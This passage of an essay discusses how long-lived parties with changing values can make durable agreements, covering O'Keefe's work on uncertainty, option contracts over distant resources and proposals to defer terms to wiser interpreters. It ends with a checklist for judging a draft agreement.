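No list of rules will cover everything, because drafters can't write a rule for a value that nobody has yet imagined. The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe separates three kinds of ignorance in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (O'Keefe, 2019). A person who flips a coin doesn't know the result but knows the possible results, so drafters could write a rule for each. If she rolls a die with an unknown number of sides, she doesn't know even the possible results. If she learns that she is going to Uzbekistan, where she has never been, she knows the outcome but not what it will be like.

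O'Keefe proposes that parties agree in advance to be bound by some later, better-informed decisions, within standards they set at the start. A standard might allow "reasonable developments" of a view and leave a judge to decide which changes qualify. Such a standard handles surprises better than a list does, but its results are harder to predict. Values add a further difficulty because the right outcome may depend on a change in what someone wants that no court can observe.

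O'Keefe also surveys option contracts, which partly avoid that difficulty. Suppose B takes resources near Earth and gives C distant ones, but buys the right to reverse part of the exchange within 10,000 years at a price fixed now. If B's successors come to want distant galaxies, they can use the option without proving that their values have changed or that they are still the same party as B. C would charge for the option because it has to keep those galaxies in a condition to be returned.

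Owen Cotton-Barratt would leave still more to the future. In reply to finm, he suggests that the parties might agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser people to interpret them fairly. This could avoid many mistakes, but it would leave a weak party with nothing definite to rely on, and the wiser people might all have grown up under the strongest party. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the summary makes a safer proposal, that the parties make ordinary deals now but state that these will give way if better reasoning about trade later succeeds. The parties could keep the fixed shares as a fallback and replace them only with terms that every party, including the weakest, accepts.

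### Checking a draft

Someone who has to judge a draft agreement could ask these questions:

1. Does it say whether each share belongs to named people, an institution, a doctrine or a line of descent, and what happens if that holder disappears?
2. If a party drifts, splits or merges, can a reader work out from the text who controls every point?
3. Could any party gain by inventing branches, hiding a change of mind or manipulating a rival's members?
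4. Is each party better off than with no agreement, both by its present values and by values it might plausibly come to hold?
5. Which promises protect other parties, and which only bind a party's own successors? The second kind should be much easier to change.
6. Who decides disputed cases, what does the judge stand to gain, and who controls the share in the meantime?
7. If a review fails, do the old terms continue, and does anyone profit from racing before it?
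8. Can a party escape because of a mistake that was evident at the signing without also being able to escape because of later regret?
9. What is left for views that have no party yet?
10. If every party wants to change a term, will the system that enforces the agreement let them?
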